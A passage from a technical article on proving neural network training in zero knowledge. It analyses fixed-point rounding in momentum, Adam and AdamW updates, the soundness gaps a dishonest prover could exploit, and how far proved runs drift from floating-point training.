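For S = 2¹⁶ and B = 64, the remainders have 22 and 16 bits, which add up to the same 38 as before.

Momentum makes steps vanish less often when the gradient is steady. A constant gradient g accumulates to g/(1 − β), which is 10g for β = 0.9. The gradient of 0.005 then produces a step of about 3.3 units, which rounds to 3. But momentum also multiplies the effective learning rate by ten, and lowering η to compensate removes this advantage.

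The average itself can get stuck. Suppose the gradient is zero, m is 5 units and β is exactly 0.9. The product is 4.5, which rounds up to 5, so the average stays at 5 for ever. In general, a positive m stays unchanged when βm is at least m − ½, which means

m ≤ 1/(2(1 − β)).

Ties round upward, so the inequality is strict for negative m. The dead zone therefore runs from −4 to 5 units for β = 0.9, from −49 to 50 for β = 0.99, and from −499 to 500 for β = 0.999.

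How the program stores β can shift the boundary. At S = 2¹⁶, the nearest integer to 0.9S is 58,982, which represents 0.899994. Five times this is just below 4.5, so an average of 5 rounds to 4 and stays there. To reproduce 0.9 exactly, the program has to multiply by 9 and divide by 10.

The same error occurs with a nonzero gradient. If the gradient is always one unit, the exact average approaches 10 units. In fixed point, the update leaves every value from 6 to 15 unchanged, so an average that starts at zero stops at 6 and one that starts above 15 stops at 15.

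A stuck average often does no harm, because its product with the learning rate η rounds to zero. The exception is when η is at least 1 − β. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, both common choices, a stuck average of 5 units gives a step of half a unit, which rounds up to one. The weight then falls by one unit at every step even though the gradient is zero, for a total of 0.15 over 10,000 steps.

### Weight decay and learning-rate schedules

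Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero by adding λW to its gradient, where λ is a small constant. Since λ and η are public, multiplying by them needs no extra witness values, but the order of the multiplications matters. With λ = 0.0005 and η = 0.001, ηλ is 0.03 units at S = 2¹⁶. A program that stored ηλ as one constant would round it to zero and apply no decay.

Adding λW to the gradient before the single rounding avoids this. Even then, decay alone moves a weight only if the weight exceeds about 15, far larger than most weights. For smaller weights, decay has an effect only when it changes how the gradient step is rounded.

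A learning-rate schedule is a public list of constants, one for each step. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Shalby, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026) stores each constant as an integer divided by a power of two, and computes the whole list in advance. Small constants can then have a finer scale than the weights. A learning rate of 0.00001 rounds to one unit at S = 2¹⁶, which is 53% too large, but 168/2²⁴ is within 0.2% of it.

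The proof must tie each constant to its step number. Otherwise the prover could apply the large learning rate from the start of the schedule to the final steps. In a recursive proof such as Kaizen's, the step number can be part of the state that each proof passes to the next. A schedule that lowers the rate when the validation loss stops improving would also require a proof of that loss.

Learning-rate schedules usually end with small rates, at which most updates round to zero. If η falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the smallest gradient that still changes a weight rises from 0.0076 to 0.76.

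Powers of two are convenient learning rates because they can be stored exactly and leave a shorter remainder. Replacing 66/2¹⁶ with 2⁻¹⁰ shortens the remainder from 38 bits to 32, but it doesn't make steps any less likely to round to zero.

### Finer weights and carried remainders

The exact update above is an extreme case of a more common remedy, storing the weights at a finer scale than the activations. Eight more bits make the limit below which updates vanish 256 times smaller. At scale 2²⁴, the step of a third of an old unit becomes 84 new units.

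The matrix products can use the finer weights directly, which adds eight bits to each Z and dA, for a total of about 8 million bits per step in zkDL's test network. Alternatively, the prover can commit to a rounded copy of the weights and use that in the products. This requires an eight-bit remainder for each weight, for a total of about 84 million bits.

Finer weights also make the dead zone of momentum more visible. If the momentum average m is stuck at 5 old units and η = 0.001, a weight at scale 2²⁴ moves by one new unit per step. Giving m a finer scale too makes the dead zone smaller in real value, though it still spans the same number of units.

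A program can also keep the original scale and carry each remainder into the next step. With D = BS², the equations are

η̂G + r_old = DΔ + r_new, with 0 ≤ r_new < D, and W ← W − Δ.

For the step of 0.33 units, the carried fraction grows to 0.33, 0.66 and 0.99. On the fourth step, the total is 1.32, so the weight moves by one unit and 0.32 remains. Rounding down causes no bias because the remainder is carried forward. DW − r follows the exact sum of the updates, so the weight is always within one unit of that sum.

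Carrying the remainder into the next step adds no new range check, because the prover already supplies a remainder for every division. But the remainder becomes part of the optimizer state, and the proof has to show that r_old is the r_new of the previous step. Otherwise the prover could choose r_old freely and add almost a full unit to any step.

The same method works for momentum decay. With β = 9/10 and no gradient, an average of 5 reaches zero after 20 steps instead of staying at 5.

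### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average result correct. Shalby and colleagues add a random integer U, drawn uniformly from 0 to D − 1, before dividing by D and rounding down. A step of 0.33 units then becomes 1 with 33% probability and 0 otherwise. A momentum average of 5 units falls to 4 about half the time, so it no longer gets stuck.

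The constraint is nearly the same as for ordinary division:

η̂G + U = DΔ + r, with 0 ≤ r < D.

If the proof only checks that U lies between 0 and D − 1, the prover can choose the rounding. Setting U = 0 always rounds down, and setting U = D − 1 rounds up unless the step is already a whole number of units. Over 10,000 steps of 0.33 units each, an honest run moves the weight by about 3,300 units, with a standard deviation of 47. A dishonest prover could move each weight separately by any total from 0 to 10,000 units, a range of 0.15 in the weight's value, and the proof would still be valid.

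The program therefore has to derive every U from a seed, the step number and the weight's position. If the prover commits to a seed before training, it can't choose the rounding during the run, but it could still try many seeds and keep the most useful one. A public seed that is released after the prover has committed to the data and initial weights prevents this. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues already use public randomness of this kind to order the training examples, and it could also seed the rounding. Their alternative, a hash function, needs no outside source. However, if the seed is a hash of the commitments, the prover can get a new seed by committing again with different random padding, as many times as its computing power allows.

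Expanding the seed into random bits can take more work than the rounding. With a 38-bit U for each of the 10.5 million weights, one step uses about 400 million random bits, or 1.6 million outputs of a 256-bit hash function. The verifier could compute these hashes itself, since the seed is public, but it would then have to do work for every weight at every step. Otherwise, the prover has to prove that the hashes were computed correctly.

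Using eight random bits for each weight reduces this to about 330,000 hash outputs, but steps smaller than 1/256 of a unit can vanish again. The survey *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (2026) lists several analyses of such limited-precision versions. A program could also reuse one random number for many weights. Each rounding would still be correct on average, but the errors would no longer be independent.

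Carrying the remainder gives a smaller error and needs no random numbers, so it seems the better choice for a proof unless storing and linking the remainders adds too much overhead.

### Evidence from low-precision training

Most experiments on lost updates come from research on faster or smaller hardware, and the remedies predate proofs of training. *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy* (Shang, 2026) traces stochastic rounding to work from 2015 and the use of a higher-precision copy of the weights to work from 2018. The 2018 method, mixed-precision training, runs the forward and backward passes in 16-bit floating point and accumulates the updates in 32-bit weights.

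Several later systems moved more of the training into integers. According to Shalby and colleagues, WAGE (2018) used low-bit integers for weights, activations and gradients but replaced batch normalisation with constant scaling. NITI (2022) performed the update in integers too, but had no momentum or learning-rate schedule and in practice scaled only to AlexNet, an early image classifier. It gave each layer one shared exponent, so channels with small gradients lost their updates when another channel had large ones. *Tin-Tin* (2025), a system for microcontrollers, adjusts the scale of the weights during training because updates can otherwise push weights beyond the 8-bit range and cause them to be clipped.

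Shalby and colleagues' method stores weights, gradients and momentum as 8-bit integers and gives each output channel its own exponent for momentum. It stores a decay of 0.9 as 230/256. A ResNet-18 image classifier reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with stochastic rounding and 89.3% with deterministic rounding. Rounding differed throughout the training step, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy difference came from the weight update.

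This method's exponents depend on the largest value in each tensor, so a prover would also have to show that it used the right maximum. Otherwise, it could use too large an exponent and erase small gradients. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fixed-point training, which has a constant scale, from integer training, whose scale depends on the data. *PRIOT* (2025) found that existing integer methods became ineffective when their scales were fixed. But those methods typically use 8-bit integers, and a proof with 32-bit values can represent a much wider range at a constant scale.

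Lost updates don't always make training worse. Shang continued training the language model Pythia-410M from a late checkpoint, with its weight matrices in an 8-bit floating-point format. In runs that kept the optimizer state, about 99.7% of these weights stayed unchanged at each step. Yet after 256 steps, rounding to nearest gave a validation loss about 0.005 to 0.006 lower than using 32-bit weights, while stochastic rounding gave a higher loss than at the start.

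The order was different when Shang trained GPT-2-type models from scratch for 10,000 steps. Stochastic rounding recovered about 89 to 92% of the loss gap between nearest rounding and 32-bit weights. Small updates probably matter more while a model still has much to learn, but the continuation runs were short and all started from one adapted checkpoint.

The problem is probably smaller in a proof than in these 8-bit results. Near a weight of 0.02, Shang's format has steps of 2⁻⁹, which are 128 times as large as the 2⁻¹⁶ steps of fixed point with S = 2¹⁶.

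Stochastic rounding can also slow training or make it diverge. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) gives a toy example in which it needed 7,700 steps on average, compared with 4,600 in 32-bit floating point, and recommends a higher learning rate. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), which used a 4-bit format, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained stably with stochastic rounding on gradients but diverged with it on weights or activations. The model may have diverged because stochastic rounding adds more error to each value than rounding to nearest does.

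Under simplifying assumptions, *FP4 All the Way* (2025) derives that training stops reducing the loss effectively once the average gradient falls below √3 times the standard deviation of the rounding noise. For gradients rounded to whole units, this threshold is roughly 0.7 units, or 0.00001 at S = 2¹⁶. Deterministic rounding doesn't add random noise, but its bias leaves an error that further training can't remove.

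## How are Adam's square root and division proved?

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The prover supplies the root and the quotient as integers, and a few range checks show that both are right. Small gradients are harder to handle because squaring makes them much smaller, so the average of the squares can round to zero. The proof of the division then has a zero divisor, and it either can't be completed or accepts any result.

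### Adam and AdamW

For each weight, Adam stores two running averages, the first moment m and the second moment v. At step t, with gradient g, it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ),

W ← W − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The second line (the bias correction) compensates for this. Common values are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. At the first step m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so the weight moves by almost exactly η, whatever the size of g.

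The size of later steps also depends mostly on the learning rate, so updates round to zero less often than in gradient descent. With η = 0.001 and S = 2¹⁶, a steady gradient of 0.005 leaves the weight unchanged in gradient descent but moves it by about 65 units per step in Adam.

AdamW, which Liang and colleagues name as a typical optimizer for language models, subtracts the weight decay term ηλW directly from the weight. If a program instead adds λW to the gradient, Adam divides the decay by √v̂ along with the rest of the update.

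### Bias correction as public constants

Taken literally, the formulas require two extra divisions per weight for m̂ and v̂. Writing c₁ = 1 − β₁ᵗ and c₂ = 1 − β₂ᵗ, and multiplying the numerator and denominator of the step by √c₂, gives

η(m/c₁) / (√(v/c₂) + ε) = (η√c₂/c₁) · m / (√v + ε√c₂).

The program can therefore use the uncorrected averages with a learning rate ηₜ = η√c₂/c₁ and an epsilon εₜ = ε√c₂. Both depend only on the step number, so the verifier can compute them itself. With the common values of β₁ and β₂, ηₜ is 0.316η at step 1, falls to 0.152η at step 12, and rises to 0.795η by step 1,000. An easy mistake is to use β₂ instead of β₁ in the denominator of ηₜ, which would make the first step 100 times too large.

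PyTorch's standard version instead divides √v by √c₂ for every weight and then adds ε, according to *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The result is the same in exact arithmetic but not in fixed point, because εₜ is 32 times smaller than ε at the first step and rounds to zero sooner.

### The integer square root

The prover supplies an integer s and shows that

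s² ≤ v < (s + 1)².

Over the integers, only one non-negative s gives a remainder r = v − s² with 0 ≤ r ≤ 2s, so the proof range-checks r and 2s − r. For v = 10, the root is s = 3, with r = 1 and 2s − r = 5. The range checks reject s = 2, where 2s − r = −2, and s = 4, where r = −6. If v has scale S², its root has scale S.

As with division, wraparound can make a false answer pass. If p = 97 and every range check allows 0 to 15, then s = 10 also passes as the square root of 10, because 10² = 100 is 3 mod 97, which gives r = 10 − 3 = 7 and 2s − r = 13, both in range. The proof must limit s so that (s + 1)² never exceeds p, which here means s ≤ 8. A 31-bit field limits s to 46,339, which represents about 0.71 when S = 2¹⁶.

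Rounding the root down causes a large relative error when v is small. For v = 8 the integer root is 2, while the true root is 2.83, so the step would be 41% too large. Multiplying v by 2¹⁶ before taking the root gives 724, which represents 724/256 = 2.828. This requires longer range checks but no extra committed values.

### Division by a secret denominator

The denominator is d = s + ε̂ₜ, where ε̂ₜ is εₜ in fixed point. To keep small learning rates accurate, the program can store ηₜ as an integer η̂ₜ at scale LS, where L is a public power of two. The step Δ, in units of the weight, is then η̂ₜm/(Ld) rounded to the nearest integer, which the doubled equation for rounded division expresses as

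2η̂ₜm + Ld = 2LdΔ + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2Ld.

The upper limit on r is secret, so a single lookup is no longer enough and the proof also needs a range check on 2Ld − 1 − r.

The table lists everything the prover adds for one weight. G is the gradient summed over a batch of B examples. Both G and v are at scale S², while the other stored values and the constants β̂₁ and β̂₂ are at scale S. A prime marks the new values of the averages and the weight.

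| Operation | Equation | Committed values | Range checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | G + BS/2 = BSg + r₁ | g, r₁ | g, r₁ |
| First moment | β̂₁m + (S − β̂₁)g + S/2 = Sm′ + r₂ | m′, r₂ | m′, r₂ |
| Second moment | β̂₂v + (S − β̂₂)g² + S/2 = Sv′ + r₃ | v′, r₃ | v′, r₃ |
| Square root | v′ = s² + r₄ | s, r₄ | s, r₄, 2s − r₄ |
| Division | 2η̂ₜm′ + Ld = 2LdΔ + r₅ | Δ, r₅ | Δ, r₅, 2Ld − 1 − r₅ |
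| New weight | W′ = W − Δ | W′ | W′ |

Adam therefore needs 11 values and 13 range checks per weight, compared with five of each for momentum and three of each for plain gradient descent. For zkDL's test network with 10.5 million weights, one Adam step would add about 115 million values and 137 million range checks, and each check on a wide value needs several lookups. In a 255-bit field, the prover could drop the first row by using G directly in the next two rows, but the remainders would be longer.

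AdamW needs no additional values. The program adds κ̂dW to η̂ₜm′ in the division, where κ̂ is the integer nearest to ηλL, so that the decay and the Adam step are rounded together. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.05 and L = 2²⁴, κ̂ is 839. If the program rounded the decay separately, the decay would round to zero for every weight below about 0.15.

ZKBoost, the system of Melissaris and colleagues, proves a similar division, because a leaf weight in a boosted tree is one secret sum divided by the total of another secret sum and a constant. It divides the absolute values and then requires the quotient to be negative exactly when only one of the inputs is negative. As printed, this rule has no valid witness for −1/2, because the quotient of the absolute values is 0, the rule requires a negative result, and another constraint forbids a negative zero. The software may treat this case separately. In Adam,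 the same problem would arise whenever a small negative step rounds to zero. The doubled equation avoids it, since d is never negative and rounding down works for a numerator of either sign.

### A first step in numbers

Suppose S = 2¹⁶ and the first gradient is 2⁻¹⁰, or 64 units at scale S. Its square, 2⁻²⁰, is about 0.06 units at scale S, which rounds to zero, but 4,096 units at scale S².

- First moment: 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, which rounds to m = 6.
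- Second moment: 0.001 × 4,096 = 4.096, which rounds to v = 4.
- Root: s = 2. An epsilon of 10⁻⁸ is 0.0007 units and rounds to zero, so d = 2.
- Step: m/d = 3, and 3 × 0.316η = 0.949η.

Exact arithmetic gives a step of η. Most of the error comes from rounding 6.4 to 6. For η = 0.001 and L = 2⁸, η̂ₜ is 5,305, and the division is 2 × 5,305 × 6 + 256 × 2 = 1,024 × 62 + 684. The weight moves by 62 units, compared with 65.5 in exact arithmetic.

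With a first gradient of 2⁻¹², or 16 units, the first moment m is 1.6 and rounds to 2, but the second moment v is 0.256 and rounds to 0. Epsilon also rounds to 0, so the denominator is zero. The same happens for every first gradient from 5 to 22 units, because m rounds to a nonzero value and v rounds to 0.

### What a zero denominator does to the proof

If d = 0, no r satisfies 0 ≤ r < 2Ld, so even an honest prover has no valid witness. A single weight with d = 0 blocks the proof of the whole step.

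A looser check can instead accept incorrect updates. The rounded division of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues lets the remainder equal twice the divisor, and its stated ranges include a divisor of zero. With d = 0 and r = 0, the equation becomes 2η̂ₜm = 0. This still has no solution when m = 2, but when m = 0 it holds for every Δ, so the prover could move the weight by any amount that the range check on Δ allows. This is harmless in their own system because the divisor in softmax is always at least S.

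Weights with m = v = 0 are common in Adam. They include the embeddings of tokens that have not yet appeared and the incoming weights of neurons that have never been active. LoRA has many more, because it adds a product AB to a frozen matrix and starts B at zero. The gradient of A contains B as a factor, so it is exactly zero for every entry of A at the first step. If the check is loose and epsilon has rounded to zero, the prover could replace all of A without violating a constraint.

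### How large must epsilon be?

To rule out a zero denominator, ε̂ₜ has to be at least one unit at every step. Since εₜ is smallest at step 1, where it equals ε√(1 − β₂), and half a unit rounds up to one, the condition is

ε ≥ 1 / (2S√(1 − β₂)).

For S = 2¹⁶ and β₂ = 0.999, the minimum ε is 0.00024, which is 24,000 times the usual 10⁻⁸. A program that adds ε after the bias correction, as PyTorch does, needs an ε of only 1/(2S), or 0.0000076.

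Raising epsilon to 0.00024 would change the training. Zhang and colleagues use m = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and v = 10⁻⁹ as representative moments from a trained model. Late in a run, when the bias correction has faded, these values give a step of 0.63η with the usual epsilon but only 0.07η with the larger one. Storing v at a finer scale is a better remedy, because the root and epsilon then have a finer scale too. The table assumes β₂ = 0.999.

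| Scale of v | Scale of s and ε | Smallest first gradient with v > 0 | Smallest usable ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ | 2⁸ | 0.087 | 0.062 |
| 2³² | 2¹⁶ | 0.00034 | 0.00024 |
| 2⁴⁸ | 2²⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2⁶⁴ | 2³² | 5.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

With v at scale 2⁴⁸, every gradient that is nonzero at scale 2¹⁶ produces a nonzero v. At 2⁶⁴, the usual epsilon also stays nonzero. A 255-bit field can easily hold these numbers, but the range checks on v and s become longer.

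A program could also set a minimum of one unit for ε̂ₜ. Wang does something similar in the proof of DeepSeek's inference, adding the integer 1 under the root of RMSNorm. For Adam, the condition would be s² ≤ v + 1 < (s + 1)², which forces s to be at least 1. At scale S² and v = 0, this has about the same effect as an epsilon of 2⁻¹⁶ outside the root.

Such a floor lets the prover finish, but the step can still be wrong. If the gradient stays at 2⁻¹², m climbs to 12 units and stays there, while v remains 0. With a denominator of one unit, the step approaches 12η late in the run, when it should be η. Lost precision therefore makes Adam's steps too long here, whereas it makes steps vanish in gradient descent. The dead zone described for momentum can also make Adam's steps too short, because v stops decaying at 500 units and its square root stays at 22 units after the gradients have shrunk.

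### How small second moments are in practice

At S = 2¹⁶, with v stored at scale S², the representative moments of Zhang and colleagues round to m = 1 and v = 4. The ratio m/√v is then 0.5 instead of 0.63, so the step is 21% too small. Storing v more finely would not be enough to fix this, because most of the error comes from rounding m from 1.3 units to 1.

Their study is about compressing saved optimizer states, where the same sensitivity appears. On one million weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, storing both moments in an ordinary 8-bit format changed the next update by more than 1% of the learning rate for 2,469 weights, and by up to 12.9%. They therefore accept compressed moments only if the resulting update stays within a tolerance for every gradient in a permitted range. The same test would suit choosing scale factors for a proof, since a small absolute error in v doesn't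 ensure a small error in the step.

Private training with secure multi-party computation has the same numerical problem. Two parties each hold a random-looking share of every number and compute on the shares together, so neither sees the values. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this method to fine-tune LoRA adapters with Adam. Their protocol assumes that both parties follow the rules and gives outsiders no proof of training. It stores every number in fixed point with 16 fractional bits, so the smallest positive number it can represent is 2⁻¹⁶. When they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to classify film reviews, 91% of the second moments were below that.

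VeilTune multiplies the gradient and epsilon by K = 2¹³ before the Adam update. The first moment becomes Km and the second K²v, and K cancels in the step:

Km / √(K²v + K²εₜ²) = m / √(v + εₜ²).

The smallest second moment that the format can hold falls from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻⁴². Xie and colleagues use ε = 0.00003 and place its square under the root, so K²εₜ² is about four units at the first step. An epsilon of 10⁻⁸ would have rounded to zero. On four classification tasks, accuracy was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training. This is encouraging evidence for Adam with constant scale factors, although the runs had at most 150 steps and trained only small adapters.

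As a safeguard, VeilTune clips q = m/√(v + εₜ²) to between −4 and 4, which would distort a proved run. The clip is based on the claim that q can't exceed 3.2, which is true at the first step. But q uses the uncorrected averages, so with a steady gradient it equals (1 − β₁ᵗ)/√(1 − β₂ᵗ), ignoring epsilon. This is 4.25 at step 2 and peaks at 6.6 at step 12, so the clip would shorten ordinary steps by up to 39% and remain active until step 64. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |m|/√v never exceeds 7.3 for these values of β₁ and β₂, so a limit of 8 would be safe. The 7.3 bound also determines how wide the range check on Δ has to be, provided v has not underflowed.

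### Lookup tables and Newton iteration

A lookup table can hold 1/√v directly, so the division by a secret number becomes a multiplication followed by an ordinary rescaling. Whoever computes the table can also apply epsilon at full precision, even if epsilon is too small for the format to represent.

1/√v is hard to approximate with a table near zero because it is very steep there. With 65,537 evenly spaced rows from 0 to 1 and linear interpolation between them, the error is below 1% only for v above about 0.00005, which corresponds to a steady gradient of about 0.007. Most of the second moments, v, in VeilTune's example are below that threshold.

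A program can avoid the steep part of 1/√v by writing v = u · 4ᵏ with u between ¼ and 1, so that 1/√v = 2⁻ᵏ/√u. Interpolating in a 257-row table of 1/√u then gives a relative error of at most 0.0013%. But the prover has to commit to k, u and the intermediate values of the interpolation and prove that they are consistent, while the integer root needs only s and a remainder.

Multi-party protocols usually compute the root by Newton iteration, which improves an estimate w of 1/√u by

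w ← ½w(3 − uw²).

VeilTune first scales v by a power of two so that the result, u, lies between ½ and 1. It finds the power by comparing v with 41 public thresholds. A straight-line guess at the inverse square root of u is then within 2.3%, and two iterations reduce the error to about one part in a million. For example, if u = 0.64, the inverse square root is 1.25, and a starting guess of 1.27 becomes 1.24952 and then 1.2499997. *Adam in Private* (2021), an earlier protocol, also scales the number first but suggests about log₂ ℓ iterations for ℓ-bit numbers, or six for 64 bits.

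Newton iteration makes sense there because no party knows v, so none can supply the root. In a proof of training, the prover knows v and can compute the root outside the proof by any method. Confirming it then takes one squaring and a few range checks, while two Newton iterations would take six products with their own roundings. Exact roots therefore look like the best default for a proof, and tables are worth considering mainly where the whole update already uses them.

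### AdamW in Verifiable Fine-Tuning

VFT, the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, commits to AdamW's m and v at every step and links consecutive steps with a hash chain. The paper's formulas for the denominator are inconsistent. The update rule divides by √v̂ + ε, but the description of the lookup table gives 1/√(v̂ + ε).

With the paper's ε = 10⁻⁸ and v̂ = 0, the update rule multiplies m̂ by 10⁸, but the lookup multiplies it by 10⁴. The gap also matters for ordinary values such as v̂ = 10⁻⁹, where the lookup's step is 3.3 times smaller than the update rule's. Putting ε² under the root, as VeilTune does, would have kept the two steps within a factor of 1.41 of each other.

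If VFT's default of 14 fractional bits applies to v̂, every value below 2⁻¹⁵ rounds to zero, so any steady gradient below 0.0055 gives a v̂ of zero. A gradient of 0.005 would then produce a step of 50η from the lookup instead of η. The paper also clips gradients at 1.0. If this limits the norm of the whole gradient, the squared entries add up to at most 1, and so do the averages v̂. At most 32,768 parameters could then have a v̂ that rounds to a nonzero value, while a rank-8 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 parameters.

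The reported results don't show such a breakdown. Compared with training without proofs, perplexity was 2.8% higher with 12 fractional bits, 2.2% higher with 14 and 2.1% higher with 20. The implementation probably stores v̂ in a finer format that the paper doesn't describe. The paper recommends 20 fractional bits to keep AdamW stable in larger models.

The paper mentions container files and verification scripts but gives no link to any code. It promises constraint counts for every run, but the only one it gives is "a few million constraints per step", in an example with adapters on three matrices of one attention block. If the matrices were 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapters had rank 8, the 13 range checks per parameter listed above would total 2.6 million, so the figure is plausible for the optimizer alone, but it can't be checked.

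VFT reports a test in which changing β₂ or the learning rate during a run made the proof fail. This supports the claim that the constants are fixed, but it doesn't test the root, the division or the treatment of epsilon, and the verifier's tolerance on each coordinate could let other errors pass. VFT is some evidence that current proof systems can handle AdamW on adapters, but the paper doesn't specify the update precisely enough for someone else to build or audit the constraints.

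### Gradient clipping

Clipping by norm shortens the whole gradient when its length n exceeds a limit C, by multiplying every entry by C/n. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). No paper discussed here gives constraints for this, but the operations above are enough to build them:

1. Sumcheck proves the sum of all squared gradient entries as the dot product of the gradient with itself.
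2. One integer square root gives n.
3. One comparison determines whether n exceeds C.
4. One division gives the factor f = C/n, or f = 1 if no clipping is needed.

These steps occur once per training step, not once per weight. Multiplying the gradient by f could require another rounding for each weight, but the program can avoid this by including f in the moment equations. Then (1 − β₁)g becomes (1 − β₁)fg, and (1 − β₂)g² becomes (1 − β₂)f²g². This adds multiplications by a secret number that all weights share and lengthens the remainders. The sum of squared gradients must also stay below p. With 10.5 million gradients of up to 32 bits each, the sum can reach 88 bits, which is too long for a 61-bit field.

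Clipping each entry separately requires comparisons for every weight. VeilTune does this to keep K²v in range, and ZKBoost clips leaf weights to between −1 and 1.

### Optimizers without a root for every weight

Sign-based methods move each weight by η in the direction opposite to the sign of its momentum. They need no second moment, root or division, and a single sign test per weight replaces the last three non-arithmetic steps of Adam. The program must define the sign of zero. Rounding also affects these methods differently from Adam, because a momentum of 0.4 units gives a full step in exact arithmetic but in fixed point rounds to zero and gives no step.

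Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, replaces the momentum matrix with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all close to 1. It divides the matrix by its norm and then usually applies five rounds of a polynomial of the form

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X,

where a, b and c are public constants. There is only one square root and one denominator for the whole matrix, and sumcheck is well suited to the matrix products. But each round contains three products. For a square matrix, rescaling after every product would mean 15 roundings per weight in each training step. A large field can postpone the rescaling to the end of a round, which leaves five, about as many as the rescalings, root and division of Adam. Muon would therefore replace the awkward operations with easier ones without necessarily reducing their number. None of the proof systems discussed here covers Muon or a sign-based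 method, so these counts come from the formulas and not from measurements.

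## How far does the proved run drift from floating-point training?

A fixed-point run of a deep network will almost certainly end with different weights from a floating-point run with the same data and seed, and the two models will answer some inputs differently. Their test accuracy can still be nearly equal. Two floating-point runs also diverge if one bit of one initial weight differs, so the divergence doesn't show that fixed-point training is worse. But because the final weights differ, the proof applies only to those from the fixed-point run.

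### Weights, outputs and accuracy

Two models can match in their weights, their outputs or their test accuracy. A commitment tests for equal weights, because changing one weight by one unit changes the hash. Equal weights imply equal outputs if both models run on the same arithmetic, and equal outputs imply equal accuracy, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Swapping two hidden neurons and their connections reorders a network's weights but doesn't change its outputs. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on 0% to 20% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap. A customer choosing a model may care only about accuracy, but an auditor checking how a model treated one loan applicant needs that particular model's output.

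### How one rounding error grows

Rounding errors are easiest to follow for a single weight w with the loss ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the weight's best value and h is the curvature. The gradient is h(w − w*). A run in exact arithmetic, which stands in for floating point here, subtracts η times this gradient at every step. The fixed-point run does the same from its own weight and adds a rounding error ρₜ of at most half a unit. If eₜ is the drift after t steps, subtracting one update from the other gives

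eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)eₜ + ρₜ.

Each step multiplies the old drift by 1 − ηh and adds a new rounding error. The table shows the drift after 1,000 steps for η = 0.01 and S = 2¹⁶, first from a single half-unit error at the start and then from a half-unit error in the same direction at every step.

| Curvature h | Factor per step | Single error | Error at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.00002 units | 50 units (0.0008) |
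| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.45 units | 476 units (0.0073) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 units | 500 units (0.0076) |
| −0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.55 units | 526 units (0.0080) |
| −1 | 1.01 | 10,480 units (0.16) | 1.05 million units (16) |

With positive curvature, both runs move towards the same minimum and old errors fade. If ηh is at most 1, the drift stays within 1/(2ηh) units however long the run lasts, which is 50 units for h = 1. A run can reach this bound, because a weight approaching the minimum from above stops about 50 units above it, where its step rounds to zero.

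When the curvature h is negative, the weight is near the top of a hill in the loss and the two runs move apart. More precision only delays this. At h = −1 the drift doubles about every 70 steps, so eight more fractional bits postpone a given drift by about 560 steps. The drift also grows when h is above 2/η, here 200, because the factor is then below −1 and each step overshoots by more than the last.

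A loss that is quadratic in many weights has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature, and the recursion holds separately along each of them. One direction of negative curvature is enough to separate the runs. The rounding error along a direction can exceed half a unit because it combines the errors of many weights. For the 10.5 million weights of zkDL's test network, this error could reach about 1,600 units in the worst case, although independent errors would mostly cancel.

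Rounding in the forward and backward passes causes an error in the gradient. The update multiplies this error by the learning rate, so at η = 0.01 a gradient error of 50 units changes the weight in one step as much as a half-unit error in rounding the weight itself. But a constant gradient error of δ units also shifts the point where the weight settles by δ/h units, where h is the curvature of the loss, and a smaller learning rate doesn't reduce that shift.

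### Biased and unbiased errors

The 50-unit bound assumes that all the errors have the same sign. Rounding down produces such errors, and they average half a unit, so without curvature the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps. It reaches 5,000 units after 10,000 steps and 500,000 units, or 7.6, after a million.

Unbiased errors partly cancel, so their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. An error spread evenly between −½ and ½ unit has a standard deviation of 0.29 units, so the typical drift is 29 units after 10,000 steps and 289 units, or 0.004, after a million. With a curvature of 1 and η = 0.01, the biased errors produce a drift of 50 units and the unbiased ones about 2.

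Rounding to the nearest integer is unbiased only when the remainders vary. If the exact step is always 0.33 units, the rounding error is always the same too, and the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps. Stochastic rounding avoids this but adds noise. In the quadratic model with exact gradients and ηh between 0 and 1, carrying the remainder into the next step keeps the drift below one unit, compared with up to 50 units for ordinary rounding at a curvature of 1.

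### Where the quadratic model fails

In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move and with each new batch. ReLU also makes the gradient jump. Suppose one neuron contributes 0.2 to a weight's gradient when its input is positive. If rounding moves that input from just above zero to just below, the contribution disappears and the next step changes by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 131 units. The factor 1 − ηh can't describe how an error of less than one unit grows to 131 units in one step.

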